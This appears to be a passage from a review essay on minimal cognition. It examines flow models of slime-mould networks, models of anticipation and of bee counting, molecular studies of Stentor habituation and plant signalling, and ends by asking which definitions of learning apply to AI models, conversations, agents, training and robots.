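Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth reported their maze experiment in *Intelligence* (2000), a short paper in *Nature*. They filled the maze with pieces of *Physarum*, which joined into a single cell, and used oatmeal as the food. The cell pruned itself within hours. Where two passages led to the same place, it tended to keep the shorter one. A short, thick tube lets the cell keep most of its body on the food while the two ends continue to exchange chemical signals.

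Reid points out that nobody has made a slime mould solve the same maze twice, so the experiments do not test learning. Reid counts the behaviour as navigation because the mould spreads through every passage and then prunes the poor routes, much as some autonomous vehicles map an area before planning a path.

In *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design* (2010), Tero, Takagi and colleagues gave Physarum a harder problem. They put 36 pieces of food on a plate, in the positions of cities around Tokyo, and a small slime mould at Tokyo itself. The slime mould spread across the plate and in about a day thinned into a network of tubes joining the food. In some runs they shone light on the areas that stood for mountains, lakes and the sea to keep the slime mould out.

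They compared 21 of these networks with the real railways, using the shortest possible network that joins all the cities as a baseline. The railways were 1.8 times as long as the baseline, and the slime mould networks averaged 1.75 times its length. In both, the average trip between two cities was about 15 per cent shorter than in the baseline. The railways withstood damage better. Breaking one link at random would cut off part of the rail network 4 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for slime mould networks grown with the light and 20 per cent for those grown without it.

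The slime moulds' networks varied, and some looked more like the railways than others. Some resemblance is expected, because any two efficient networks connecting the same cities will share many routes. But engineers planned the railways with maps, whereas no part of the slime mould senses the whole plate.

### Tubes that widen with use

Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, had already explained how a cell could solve a maze without such a view. They started with the standard physics of fluid moving through a narrow pipe:

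Q = (πa⁴ ÷ 8κ) × (p₁ − p₂) ÷ L

Here Q is the flow, a is the radius of the tube, κ (kappa) is the thickness of the fluid, L is the length of the tube, and p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at its ends. The first bracket depends only on the fluid and the width of the tube, so we can replace it with a single number, the conductivity D:

Q = D × (p₁ − p₂) ÷ L

A tube twice as wide has 16 times the conductivity. The model treats one piece of food as a pump and the other as a drain, and keeps the total flow between them constant. At every junction, as much fluid must flow out as flows in, and this is enough to work out the flow in every tube.

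The next step is to let the tubes change. In the living cell, tubes with a strong flow thicken and those with a weak flow wither, probably because the moving fluid stretches the protein fibres in the tube wall and lines them up. The evidence for this did not specify an exact formula, so Tero and his co-authors had to choose one. The simplest, with suitable units, is

dD/dt = |Q| − D

The left side is the rate at which conductivity changes. Flow in either direction increases conductivity, and without flow it decays. A dead end has no flow, so it loses 63 per cent of its conductivity in each unit of time and has almost none left after five.

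Now suppose that two tubes connect the same pieces of food, one of length 1 and the other of length 2. The total flow is 1, and both tubes start with a conductivity of 1. The pressure difference is the same for both, so the flow divides in proportion to D ÷ L, which is 1 for the short tube and 0.5 for the long one:

flow in the short tube = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

flow in the long tube = 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33

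The short tube's conductivity therefore changes at a rate of 0.67 − 1 = −0.33, and the long tube's at 0.33 − 1 = −0.67. Both tubes shrink at first, because the flow is too small to maintain two tubes of this width, but the long one shrinks twice as fast. After 0.1 units of time, their conductivities are about 0.97 and 0.93, and the short tube carries slightly more of the flow than before. Repeating the calculation in small time steps gives the values in the table.

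| Time | Conductivity, short tube | Conductivity, long tube | Flow, short tube | Flow, long tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Between times 1 and 2 the short tube starts to grow again, and eventually it carries all the flow. The long tube then gets only half the flow it needs to maintain itself, so it keeps shrinking. Each tube responds only to its own flow, so nothing in the cell has to measure or compare the two routes. The short tube survives because the two share a fixed total flow.

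Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma (2011), in *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths*, proved that the same thing happens in any network whose tubes are all open at the start, whatever their initial conductivities. If there is a single shortest route, every tube outside it disappears. They proved this by showing that a quantity combining the total amount of tube with the network's capacity to carry fluid keeps falling until the network settles.

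This guarantee depends on the exact growth rule. Tero and colleagues also tried making growth proportional to a power of the flow, |Q|^μ. If μ (mu) is less than 1, both tubes survive. If it is more than 1, the longer tube can outlast the shorter one if its starting conductivity is sufficiently higher. When μ is 2, for example, only the tube with the larger starting value of D ÷ L² survives, so a tube of length 2 outlasts one of length 1 if it starts with more than four times the conductivity.

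The model's inventors thought a third version was more realistic. Real tubes have a maximum width, so in this version growth levels off. It can keep several routes open when the flow is strong, as Physarum does when it has little food to cover and more of its body is free to form connections. The proof that the model finds the shortest path applies to a different growth rule, and Bonifaci and colleagues left the behaviour of other rules as an open question.

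The Tokyo team used the levelling-off version and chose two pieces of food at random at each step to act as pump and drain. By adjusting the total flow and the exponent, they got a network very similar to the railways. A match without any adjustment would have been stronger evidence. With other settings, the model balanced robustness against total length better than either the railways or the slime moulds.

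The maze model also starts after the hardest part of the search, when the cell already fills the maze and has reached the food. It explains how Physarum prunes a network, but not how it finds food or chooses between foods of different quality.

### Slowing down before the cold

Anticipation seems harder to explain in terms of plumbing, because the organism has to respond to something that hasn't happened yet. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) let pieces of Physarum crawl along a narrow lane in warm, humid air. After a few hours they made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes at a time, three times at regular intervals, usually an hour apart. Nearly all the slime moulds slowed down each time. An hour after the third cool spell the air stayed warm, but about half of them slowed down anyway.

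The effect was brief and unreliable. Of 121 slime moulds tested at hourly intervals, 40 per cent never slowed at the expected time, 30 per cent did so once, and 10 per cent did so three times. The overall rate was similar for intervals between 30 and 90 minutes. After the slowing had died out, a single cool spell made between 33 and 63 per cent slow again an hour later, depending on when the spell came. Saigusa and colleagues compare this to recall but doubt that Physarum can really recall the rhythm, because the slowing did not return with intervals of 40 or 80 minutes.

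One model explains the slime mould's behaviour by the many chemical cycles inside the cell. It represents each cycle as a clock hand that turns at its own fixed rate. Normally the hands point in all directions, so their effects on the cell's speed cancel out. A cool spell pushes all of them toward the position that slows the cell. When the spells come an hour apart, hands that take about an hour to go round are back in the same place for each one, so three spells gather them together. Faster and slower hands are at different points each time and stay scattered. An hour after the last spell, the gathered hands return together to the slowing position, and the cell slows down without another cool spell.

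The hands then drift apart because their rates differ slightly, but hands with the same rate stay together, and one more cool spell can line up the different groups again. This explains how a single spell might revive the rhythm, but not why it did so only at hourly intervals, since the model treats all rates alike. The rule for each hand is simple, but the simulation used 1,000 hands at each of more than 400 rates, and it assumes that the cell has cycles of almost every length in the range those rates cover.

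Pershin, La Fontaine and Di Ventra (2008), in *Memristive model of amoeba's learning*, needed only four electronic components. Two of them, an inductor and a capacitor, make the voltage swing back and forth with a fixed period:

period = 2π × √(inductance × capacitance) = 2π × √(2 × 1) ≈ 8.9 seconds

A resistor damps the swings. The last component is a memristor, whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. Voltage pulses stand in for the cool spells. If they arrive about 8.9 seconds apart, each one adds to the swing left by the one before, like well-timed pushes on a playground swing. Once the swings are large enough, the memristor's resistance rises and the swings die away more slowly. The voltage then keeps dipping at the times when further pulses would have come. After irregular pulses, these dips are much smaller.

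*Memory effects in complex materials and nanoscale systems* (2010) reports that other researchers have built a very similar circuit. Calling such a circuit cognitive would be odd, but it also does less than the slime mould. It learns only intervals of about 8 to 10 seconds, close to its own period, while Physarum responded to intervals that differed by a factor of three. Pershin and colleagues suggest combining several circuits with different periods. Unlike Saigusa's team, they think the chemical cycles provide a rhythm but the memory lies in channels that the moving fluid opens in the cell's gel.

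In a third account, memory is stored in a network's connections. Bruna and Gyllingberg (2025), in *Cognition without neurons*, simulated 48 nodes in a honeycomb pattern that pass energy to their neighbours. Each node has a target level of energy. A node with too little energy strengthens its incoming connections and lowers its target, and a node with too much does the opposite. They gave the network a signal that alternated between on and off for 500 steps, then left it off. At the next step, when the signal would have come on again, the network's activity was almost perfectly correlated with earlier "on" patterns and only weakly with "off" ones, and it then faded.

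A correlation measures how similar two patterns are in shape and does not depend on their strength, so a very faint echo would score as well as a full response. A high score therefore does not show that the echo could slow a slime mould down. Bruna and Gyllingberg do not claim that Physarum works this way, and they point out that its anticipation is also short-lived.

*A mathematical model for period-memorizing behavior in Physarum plasmodium* (2009) adds another model of the slowing. Since several quite different mechanisms can produce it, we can learn little from observing it about which of them, if any, the organism uses.

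### Small networks for number and sameness

Models of bees have a similar problem, but biologists know more about the neurons that might be involved. *Counting insects* describes an earlier model that used 530 units to estimate up to five items seen all at once. Vasas and Chittka needed only four units because their simulated bee scans the shapes one at a time, like a real bumblebee.

The first neuron responds whenever the view changes between dark and bright, as when the bee crosses the edge of a shape. It feeds two memory neurons whose activity fades with time, like the level of the leaky bucket used to model habituation in Stentor. The first memory neuron gets strong input, so its activity is close to its maximum after any recent change. The second gets weak input, so its activity rises a little with each change and roughly reflects how many there have been. The fourth neuron subtracts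 the second memory neuron's activity from the first's, so its output is high after a few shapes and low after many.

A bee trained to choose fewer shapes lands if the output is still high when it finishes scanning. A bee trained to choose more follows the opposite rule, and neither has to compare two displays. The network does about as well as the honeybees in the study of zero. It also distinguishes numbers more accurately when the difference between them is larger, and tends to choose the empty card when the task is to choose fewer.

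However, the four neurons do not include the memory a real bee would need to keep track of which shapes it had already visited. Nobody recorded the bees' flight paths in the study of zero, so Vasas and Chittka assumed that each bee passed over every shape exactly once. They acknowledge that it is not fully clear how real bees remember which shapes they have visited.

The connections also had to have the right strengths, and *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* points out that Vasas and Chittka set these by hand. That paper's own model uses only one neuron, but of a more elaborate kind. The number of neurons is therefore a poor measure of how simple a model is, because the number needed depends on how much each neuron can do, how much the bee's movements simplify the task, and how much the modeller sets in advance.

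*Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) keeps closer to the anatomy of the bee. It models Giurfa's experiment on sameness and difference with circuits in the mushroom bodies, parts of the insect brain important for learning. Kenyon cells, which are neurons in the mushroom bodies, respond up to 50 per cent less when a stimulus is repeated, and this reduction lasts several minutes. The model adds a group of inhibitory neurons that fire only when the Kenyon cells respond strongly, so they fire for a new stimulus but not for one the bee has just encountered.

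These neurons inhibit the bee's tendency to approach, and learning changes the strength of that inhibition. When a bee being trained to choose the matching arm of the maze enters the other one and finds no sugar, the inhibition gets stronger, and the bee becomes less likely to approach anything new. The inhibition gets weaker if the bee is being trained to choose the non-matching arm and finds sugar there. Because the neurons respond to any kind of novelty, a rule learned with one set of stimuli also works with others.

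A version with only five nodes can learn both rules. The full version also learns ordinary associations, and it fits the bees' gradual improvement over 60 trials and their accuracy of roughly 75 per cent. When Cope and colleagues prevented learning in the inhibitory pathway, the full model could no longer learn sameness or difference. But the recordings from real bees show only that the Kenyon cells respond less to repeated stimuli. The idea that the inhibitory neurons use this weaker response to guide the bee's choices is a hypothesis.

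The model shows how a bee could succeed by approaching or avoiding whatever seems familiar. It may also weaken the evidence from the test in which a bee chooses between two new pairs, one matching and one not. If the bee inspects the two items in a pair one at a time, the second item in the matching pair will already be familiar, so the same circuit might be enough to tell the pairs apart.

People draw opposite conclusions from such networks. Vasas and Chittka write that theirs works "without requiring any form of concept or 'understanding'", and they cite earlier modelling that makes a similar case about sameness. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* concludes that a small brain with simple structures can support conceptual knowledge. The two papers do not disagree about what the bees did or whether a small circuit could do it.

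### What follows if a simple model is enough

Someone who uses a simple model to argue against cognition usually claims that the behaviour does not require a complex process, that the organism therefore probably uses a simple one, and that simple processes are not cognitive. The model by itself supports only the first claim.

That is still an important result. Suppose an observer expects a bee with a concept of number to pass a certain test 90 per cent of the time, and a bee with only simple routines to pass it 5 per cent of the time. A pass then favours the concept by 90 to 5, or 18 to 1. If someone builds a network of four neurons that passes 80 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 90 to 80, which is little better than even. The bee's success was never as good evidence of a concept as the observer thought.

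Nakagaki and Yamada, in *Morphogenesis of tube network in true slime mold*, suggest that waves in a non-living chemical mixture, the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, may also be able to navigate a maze. Brancazio and Meyer, in *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, argue that one of the main uses of models like Beer's simulated agent is to correct assumptions about what a behaviour requires. A model that produces a behaviour without an ingredient people thought essential, such as representations, shows that an explanation of the behaviour may not need it.

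A model that reproduces a behaviour does not show that the organism works the same way. A calculator and a child can both add 7 and 5, but we can't learn how the child does it by studying the calculator's circuits. Sceptics often answer that we should prefer the simplest explanation until something rules it out. This is reasonable for a single behaviour, but a bee uses one brain for everything. If the sceptic needs one small network for number, another for sameness and others for string-pulling and ball-rolling, a more general ability might be the simpler explanation overall. Cope's full model avoids some of this need for separate networks because one circuit learns both sameness and several kinds of association.

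The claim that simple processes cannot be cognitive needs a separate argument, because modelling a behaviour cannot establish it. The drift-diffusion model reproduces many human choices with little more than a running total and a threshold, yet nobody concludes that people do not make decisions. For the same reason, a simple model of a bee's choice does not show that bees lack cognition.

The sceptic can reply that if simplicity does not exclude the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction and the memristor circuit from cognition, defenders of minimal cognition have to say what does. Brancazio and Meyer answer that a behaviour counts as cognitive because of what it does for the organism. For example, Physarum and some oil droplets both avoid their own trails. When Physarum has no unexplored ground left, it stops avoiding its trail, which helps it keep looking for food. The droplets do not adjust like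 this, and avoiding the trail does nothing for them.

McGivern is reluctant to treat such droplets as mere models of cognition because of a theory of models from physics. On that theory, a simplified simulation of a fluid explains real fluids because it shares the features that make them flow. Flowing fluids have a set of essential features in common, but Brancazio and Meyer deny that cognitive behaviours do. They think studying a droplet can correct our assumptions about what a behaviour requires even if the droplet is not cognitive.

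Unlike most modellers, Bruna and Gyllingberg argue that their network meets a condition for minimal cognition, because it reorganises itself in response to its surroundings instead of merely resisting change. But a node in the simulation keeps working even when it runs out of energy. Anyone who ties cognition to a system's survival could accept that the network anticipates the signal and still deny that it has anything at stake.

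Defining cognition in terms of representation doesn't make the question easier. In Vasas and Chittka's network, the counting neuron's activity represents the number of edges the bee has crossed. It can misrepresent that number, because the activity fades and a delay during the scan would make the count too low. Adams could object that the activity represents a number only because the modellers interpret it that way. But a real bee with such a neuron would use the count to find sugar without anyone interpreting it. The network's small size doesn't affect whether that is enough for non-derived content.

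Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki treated a simple mechanism as compatible with intelligence. They presented their equations as an account of how a cell processes information without a central processor, and concluded that the levelling-off rule explains the cell's "intelligent control" of its shape.

### Tests that could prove a model wrong

A model that matches an organism's successes may still make different mistakes. Vasas and Chittka's network could choose an empty card over one with two shapes, but bees failed at this. The network's better performance counts against it as a description of how bees do the task.

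Vasas and Chittka also list ways to test their model on real bees. If it is right, a bee that has to pause during its scan should underestimate the number of shapes, and one that has to view them from further away should make more mistakes. Bees should also be unable to learn to choose the middle of three numbers, such as three shapes over both two and four, because the four-neuron network can only produce a preference for high values or low ones.

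The flow model allows a similar test. An experimenter could let a slime mould build a thick tube along a long route, then connect the same food with a shorter, much thinner tube. If tube growth is proportional to flow, the shorter tube should always take over eventually. If growth increases more than proportionally with flow, the long tube could survive because of its head start, and the cell would keep the worse route.

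## Studies of the internal mechanism

A behavioural test can separate two explanations only if they predict different behaviour. When they don't, researchers have to look inside the organism, for example by blocking a molecule or numbing part of a brain and seeing which abilities this impairs.

### Receptors and enzymes in Stentor

Animals generally need to make new proteins to form memories that last a day or more, so drugs that stop protein production usually prevent such memories. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Deepa Rajan, Wallace Marshall and colleagues gave Stentor two of these drugs, cycloheximide and puromycin. The treated cells stopped contracting in response to taps sooner than usual and took longer to recover the response, although the researchers had expected the drugs to impair habituation.

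This makes sense if habituation removes something the cell has to rebuild. Rajan and Marshall (2024), in *Cellular cognition*, describe a model in which taps act on touch receptors linked to ion channels, and the cell contracts if the electrical change is large enough. Each tap also inactivates or destroys some receptors, and the cell recovers by making new ones. Suppose a cell starts with 100 receptors, each tap disables a tenth of those still working, and the cell makes four replacements before the next tap. After ten taps it has about 61 working receptors. A cell that cannot make replacements has about 35, and it stays unresponsive until it can make proteins again.

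Cells often change how a protein works by attaching a small chemical tag called a phosphate group. Enzymes called kinases attach these tags, and phosphatases remove them. Drugs that inhibit these enzymes impaired habituation, so the treated cells kept contracting at taps that other cells had begun to ignore. The drugs might have made the cells ill, but illness does not easily explain why extra calcium in the water improved habituation.

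Rajan and colleagues therefore suspect that each tap lets calcium into the cell, where it activates a kinase called CaMKII. They think the kinase then tags the touch receptors and makes them less sensitive. Neurons also use CaMKII to change the sensitivity of their surface receptors. Marshall told UCSF that neurons may have "borrowed" the mechanism from single cells that could already learn.

The evidence for CaMKII is indirect. A drug called KN-93 made Stentor habituate more slowly and less completely, but it blocks certain calcium channels as well as CaMKII, so it may have worked by keeping calcium out of the cell. RNA interference, which reduces the output of a chosen gene, is more selective. According to Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, the team used it against a different calcium-binding protein and the cells habituated faster, so that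 protein seems to slow habituation. Using the same method against Stentor's versions of CaMKII would test the proposed mechanism more directly.

The team also found that when a habituated cell divides, its daughters can remain habituated. This fits the idea that the memory is in receptors all over the cell's surface, since each daughter inherits part of that surface.

If the receptors do hold the memory, Wood was right about where the change happens, but Stentor could still be either habituating or merely adapting. The receptor model also doesn't explain why Doan and colleagues found that cells at first contracted more at a weak tap when a strong one followed it. Inactivating receptors can only make a cell less responsive, so the increase needs another mechanism, whether it was conditioning or sensitization.

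The contrast with animals is also not so sharp. *Roles of Calcium/Calmodulin-Dependent Kinase II in Long-Term Memory Formation in Crickets* describes crickets that learned to associate an odour with water. After one training trial, they remembered the odour for several hours without needing new proteins. They needed new proteins to form the memory that followed two or three trials, which lasted at least a day. Stentor's habituation also lasts for hours, so its ability to habituate without new proteins is not unusual. The more surprising finding is that stopping protein production speeds habituation up.

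### Tubes, salt and slime

According to *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum*, how *Physarum* stores memories is still controversial, and there is probably more than one mechanism. Researchers have proposed at least three.

In 2021 Mirna Kramar and Karen Alim reported that Physarum can store the location of food in the widths of its tubes. Food makes the nearby part of the cell release a softening agent, which the flowing fluid carries through the network. Tubes that receive a lot of it widen, and since wider tubes carry more fluid, they receive even more, while other tubes shrink. Reid suggests that the cell retrieves this memory when it meets new food in the same direction. Alim told Live Science that the agent's chemical composition is unknown.

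Other networks can store a location in a similar way. Bhattacharyya, Zwicker and Alim (2022), in *Memory Formation in Adaptive Networks*, showed mathematically that a network that adapts to flow, as blood vessels do, can retain the position of a past load in its shape. The memory depends on links disappearing permanently, because a tube that has only narrowed could widen again when the flow changes and erase the record. Anyone who counts Physarum's tubes as a memory therefore has to either accept that blood vessels can have one too or explain what blood vessels lack.

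Physarum's tolerance of salt seems to have a different basis. Dussutour's group found that slime moulds absorb sodium as they get used to salty bridges, and this absorbed sodium may be all their memory consists of. Trained slime moulds still tolerated salt after drying out and lying dormant for a month, which Alzagatiti, Glanzman and colleagues (2026) cite in *Neurons Are All You Need* as evidence of long-term memory. But sodium does not break down, so a dried cell could still contain it a month later whether or not the cell had stored any information.

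Reid also describes an experiment by Smith-Ferguson and colleagues in which repeated exposure instead made slime moulds more likely to avoid salt. The researchers suggested that their slime moulds had accumulated more salt. If so, the amount of salt in the cell matters more than whether the cell has been exposed to it before, which fits a change in the cell's chemistry better than learning that salt is harmless.

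Physarum also leaves a slime trail that marks where it has been. In 2012 Reid and colleagues placed a U-shaped trap between slime moulds and sugar. On clean jelly, a slime mould could avoid the ground it had already covered, which helped it get out. On jelly already coated with slime, it could not distinguish its own trail from the background and did much worse. It did not need the trail in simpler surroundings. In later tests by Smith-Ferguson and colleagues, the trail helped slime moulds through open mazes and simple labyrinths but not through complex ones, where a slime mould that had entered a dead end was slow to go back over its own slime.

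The coated jelly shows that the cell relied on something outside its body to escape the trap, though an observer who saw only the escape might have supposed that it had an internal map. Sims and Julian Kiverstein argue that this is a case of extended cognition, in which part of an organism's cognition takes place outside its body. Philosophers often illustrate the idea with a man whose memory is failing and who uses a notebook as other people use their memory.

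The experiment cannot show that the trail is part of the slime mould's memory. A hiker who loses a map also gets lost more easily, but most people would call the map a tool. Physarum also responds to other slime moulds' trails. It avoids places that starved clones have explored and is attracted to the trails of well-fed clones. If a trail is a memory, a slime mould can use a memory of somewhere it has never been. People who think memories must belong to the individual that formed them will see this as a reason to reject the extended view, but those who care only about what the trail does can accept it.

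### Numbing part of a bee's brain

Biologists can test ideas about bees more precisely because they know which parts of the brain are important for learning. In 2015 Jean-Marc Devaud, Giurfa and colleagues silenced honeybees' mushroom bodies with an anaesthetic, then trained the bees with odours and sugar. The bees could still learn that one odour meant sugar and another did not, but they could not learn tasks that depended on combinations of odours. In one such task, two odours each meant sugar alone but not when mixed, as in the XOR problem. In another, only the mixture meant sugar.

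The simple task served as a control, because bees that could not smell, extend their tongues or form associations would have failed it too. But a general disturbance could still explain the result, since harder tasks may suffer first. Devaud and colleagues made this explanation less likely by blocking the inhibitory transmitter GABA at two sites. The bees had trouble with combinations when it was blocked in the calyces, where the mushroom bodies receive their input, but not when it was blocked in the lobes, where the output leaves. The effect of a general disturbance would not obviously depend on the site, so the researchers suspected a particular circuit of inhibitory neurons that run from the lobes back to the calyces.

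This complicates Chittka's argument that the circuits for simple associations can also solve XOR, because real bees seem to need additional circuitry for combinations, at least while learning them. However, experimenters teach both tasks by conditioning, and the mushroom bodies also help store and retrieve simpler memories, so this does not establish a boundary between conditioning and cognition.

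A similar experiment could test Cope and colleagues' model of sameness and difference, which also relies on inhibitory neurons. If the model is right, blocking these neurons should prevent a bee from learning to choose the matching arm of a maze but leave its simple associations intact. If the bee could still learn to match, it would have to be using another mechanism.

### Electrical and calcium signals in plants

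Biologists know a good deal about how signals travel through plants. Mallatt and colleagues explain that touch, cold or light can trigger an action potential in a plant cell. It usually begins when calcium enters the fluid inside the cell, whereas an animal's action potential depends on fast sodium channels that land plants lack. The plant's signal moves through the phloem, the tissue that carries sugars, at 4 to 60 centimetres a second, compared with half a metre to 100 metres a second for animal signals. Wounds and burns produce a slower signal, which covers about a millimetre a second and fades with distance. The plant then needs ten minutes to several hours before it can produce another.

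During a plant's action potential, potassium and chloride leave the cell. This changes the balance of water across the membrane, whereas an animal's action potential barely affects it. Mallatt and colleagues infer that plants use these signals mainly to control water and other immediate bodily functions, not to integrate information as nervous systems do. Their evidence for the role of water is good, but a signal that moves water can also carry information. For instance, the slow signal from a wound helps trigger the plant's chemical defences.

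To explain associative learning in a pea, biologists would have to find where in the plant the effects of a breeze and of light converge, and show that pairing the two causes a lasting change there. Nobody has established such a mechanism in any plant. The lack of one is only weak evidence that plants cannot learn by association, since it is hard to trace the mechanism of an effect that other laboratories cannot reliably reproduce. But electrical and calcium signals cannot substitute for the missing behavioural evidence, because plants would need them for growth and defence even if they never learned.

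### From shared molecules to shared cognition

Many molecules important for animal memory also occur in single cells. Alzagatiti and colleagues point out that ciliates and cellular slime moulds, for example, have the signalling pathway in which a small molecule, cyclic AMP, activates the enzyme protein kinase A. They argue that learning is so useful that it probably evolved long before neurons, and that animals are unlikely to have discarded mechanisms that had worked for billions of years. They conclude that brains store long-term memories inside cells, through changes in the DNA and the chemical marks that control it, rather than in synapses.

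Gershman is more cautious. He told Refractor that similarities between Stentor and neurons "hint at the possibility" that brains still use learning mechanisms that first evolved in single cells. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but two organisms can share a molecule without using it for the same purpose. Protein kinase A also helps control the heartbeat and the release of sugar from the liver. Plants have receptors for glutamate, an important transmitter in animal brains, but these receptors seem mainly to control the flow of calcium.

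Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims describe how biologists learned a similar lesson from the genes that control development. Evolution can give an old gene a new role, so finding the same gene at work in two animals does not prove that the structures it helps to build have a common origin. Stentor and neurons may likewise have inherited CaMKII from a common ancestor but begun using it for learning separately. Biologists could investigate this by studying what the enzyme does in many related species. Organisms often lose traits, so Mallatt and colleagues also reject the assumption, relied on by supporters of cell consciousness, that evolution rarely discards useful ones.

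Kidney cells are a further problem for the view that shared molecules are enough for cognition. In *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells*, Bonzanni, Rouleau and colleagues (2020) gave human embryonic kidney cells a light-sensitive protein and exposed them to repeated light. The cells' electrical response declined and later recovered, and it depended on the strength and frequency of the light and on earlier stimulation. Kidney cells share a genome and much of their signalling machinery with neurons. If that machinery and a declining response were enough for cognition, these kidney cells would have it.

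The comparison between Stentor and neurons is stronger because the proposed steps match as well as the molecules. In both, calcium activates a kinase, CaMKII, which changes the sensitivity of receptors. Neurons, however, are best known for using CaMKII to strengthen synapses, while Stentor seems to use it to weaken a response. This difference is unimportant if learning means any lasting change in sensitivity caused by experience, but it matters more if learning means linking two events, because nobody has shown that Stentor's pathway can do that.

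### From a different mechanism to "not real learning"

Sceptics may infer from a difference in mechanism that an organism does not really learn. According to Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, Loy and colleagues argued in their 2021 review that there is no irrefutable evidence that what people call learning or memory in organisms without neurons resembles what cognitive scientists study. This is a fair challenge to some of the experiments, especially those on salt. But it does not follow that learning requires synapses or the particular chemistry that animals use. A cricket can form a memory with or without new proteins, depending on how much training it has had, and both kinds of memory count as learning.

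The mechanism also matters because fatigue and habituation can produce the same decline in a response, and biologists distinguish them by what causes the decline. *Habituation based synaptic plasticity and organismic learning in a quantum perovskite* describes habituation in a crystal, samarium nickelate, and compares it with habituation in Physarum.

Definitions of learning that leave out the mechanism can therefore be too broad. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines learning as a change in a system's internal state caused by a stimulus, followed by an appropriate change in its behaviour toward the same stimulus. A slime mould that has absorbed salt meets this definition. Tanned skin arguably does too, because it has changed in response to sunlight and now burns less easily.

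Researchers therefore need to say which features of a mechanism matter before they compare organisms. *Habituation as optimal filtering* starts from the fact that defensive responses have drawbacks for Mimosa and Stentor, so each does better if it responds only to real threats. Habituation solves this problem, and on this view the feature that matters is the use of past stimuli to estimate whether the next one is dangerous. Stentor's receptors could do this, but it is hard to see what danger the kidney cells would be estimating when a light flashes in their dish.

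Other researchers look for the arrangement of parts that produces the known features of habituation. Rajan and Marshall describe a study by Eckert and colleagues, who modelled networks of chemical reactions inside a cell. Simple circuits produced a declining response, but the decline and recovery depended on the frequency of the stimulus only when two circuits were connected in series. Even then, the model did not show dishabituation, in which a different stimulus restores the response to the original one. By this standard, a kidney cell with the right arrangement of parts could count as habituating, even if it had no danger to assess.

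These two standards classify the kidney cell differently, but under both, whether Stentor qualifies depends on experiments. A rule that learning requires synapses would exclude both Stentor and language models before anyone examined their internal mechanisms.

Associative learning might require that the effects of two events meet somewhere in the organism, that a change there depends on the timing of the events, and that this change alters the response to one event alone. A bee can meet these conditions with neurons, and a single cell might meet them with an enzyme that needs two signals to activate it. Absorbing salt does not meet them, because there is no second event. In Stentor, researchers could look for a molecule that changes when a weak tap comes just before a strong one, but not when the same taps come further apart.

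## What each definition says about AI systems

Biologists who disagree about whether a Stentor learns can agree on where it begins and ends, because it is a single cell. People who disagree about AI may have different systems in mind. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her dog's name is Biscuit. The chatbot uses the name correctly ten minutes later, but cannot give it the next day in a new conversation. Whether anything learned the name depends on which system we mean.

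### Five systems that people call AI

The model itself is a set of numerical weights and the rules for using them. It takes the text so far as input, produces the next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and starts again. Using the model does not change its weights, so it did not learn the dog's name. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare the model to Leonard Shelby, the main character in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to carry out his plans.

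A conversation is a larger system made up of the model and its context, the text of the exchange so far. This system did retain the name, because the user's message was still in the context when the model produced its later reply. People who refuse to call Physarum's slime trail a memory because it lies outside the cell would presumably refuse to call a model's context a memory too.

An agent is a model with extra software that lets it act over many steps. Barandiaran and Almendros list five kinds of additions: memory that outlasts a conversation, planning, checks on the model's own output, tools such as web browsers, and exchanges with other agents. An agent that saves the dog's name in a file and reads the file the next day retains the name for as long as the file exists.

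Training does change the weights. It compares the model's prediction with the actual next token in a text and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Training GPT-3, a model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The changes last, but training usually ends before people use the model. Engineers can also connect a model to a robot's cameras and motors, so that its outputs move the robot and the results come back as new input.

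The boundary could also be drawn elsewhere. One could judge the hardware, although Barandiaran and Almendros point out that it operates the same way whatever it is processing. Solé and colleagues suggest treating a person and an AI system that work closely together as one composite cognitive system. The pair would pass most tests of cognition, but the person would pass them without the AI, so we would learn little about the AI.

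People can easily combine evidence from different systems without noticing. Someone might observe that training changes a model's weights, that agents keep files and that robots handle objects, and conclude that the chatbot on their phone learns, remembers and interacts with the physical world.

### The six definitions applied to them

| Criterion | Model with fixed weights | Conversation | Agent with memory and tools | Training process | Robot |
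|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor coordination in a living system | No, it neither senses nor moves | No, it only exchanges text | No, it acts through software and is not alive | No, it changes weights, not its position | No, but only because it is not alive |
| Biogenic capacities | No, it has no needs to meet | No, what it retains serves the user | No, its memory and choices serve a task | No, it serves the developers' target | No, though recharging itself would bring it closer |
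| Regulation of its own viability | No, its outputs do not preserve it | No, it does nothing to keep itself going | Rarely, only if its actions keep it running | No, a low error is not survival | Partly, if it manages its power and avoids damage |
| Representations that can be wrong | Only while it is running | Probably, as its internal states can misrepresent facts | Probably, and it can check some of them | No, it produces them but does not use them | Probably, and its sensors connect them to objects |
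| Learning | No, its weights do not change | Disputed, as any improvement ends with the context | Yes, if its stored notes are part of it | Yes, examples change the weights lastingly | Only if it keeps records or updates its weights |
| Efficient search | Only while it is running | Yes, it finds answers faster than chance | Yes, and it can try another route | Yes, it reduces error faster than random changes would | Yes, it can reach a place by several routes |

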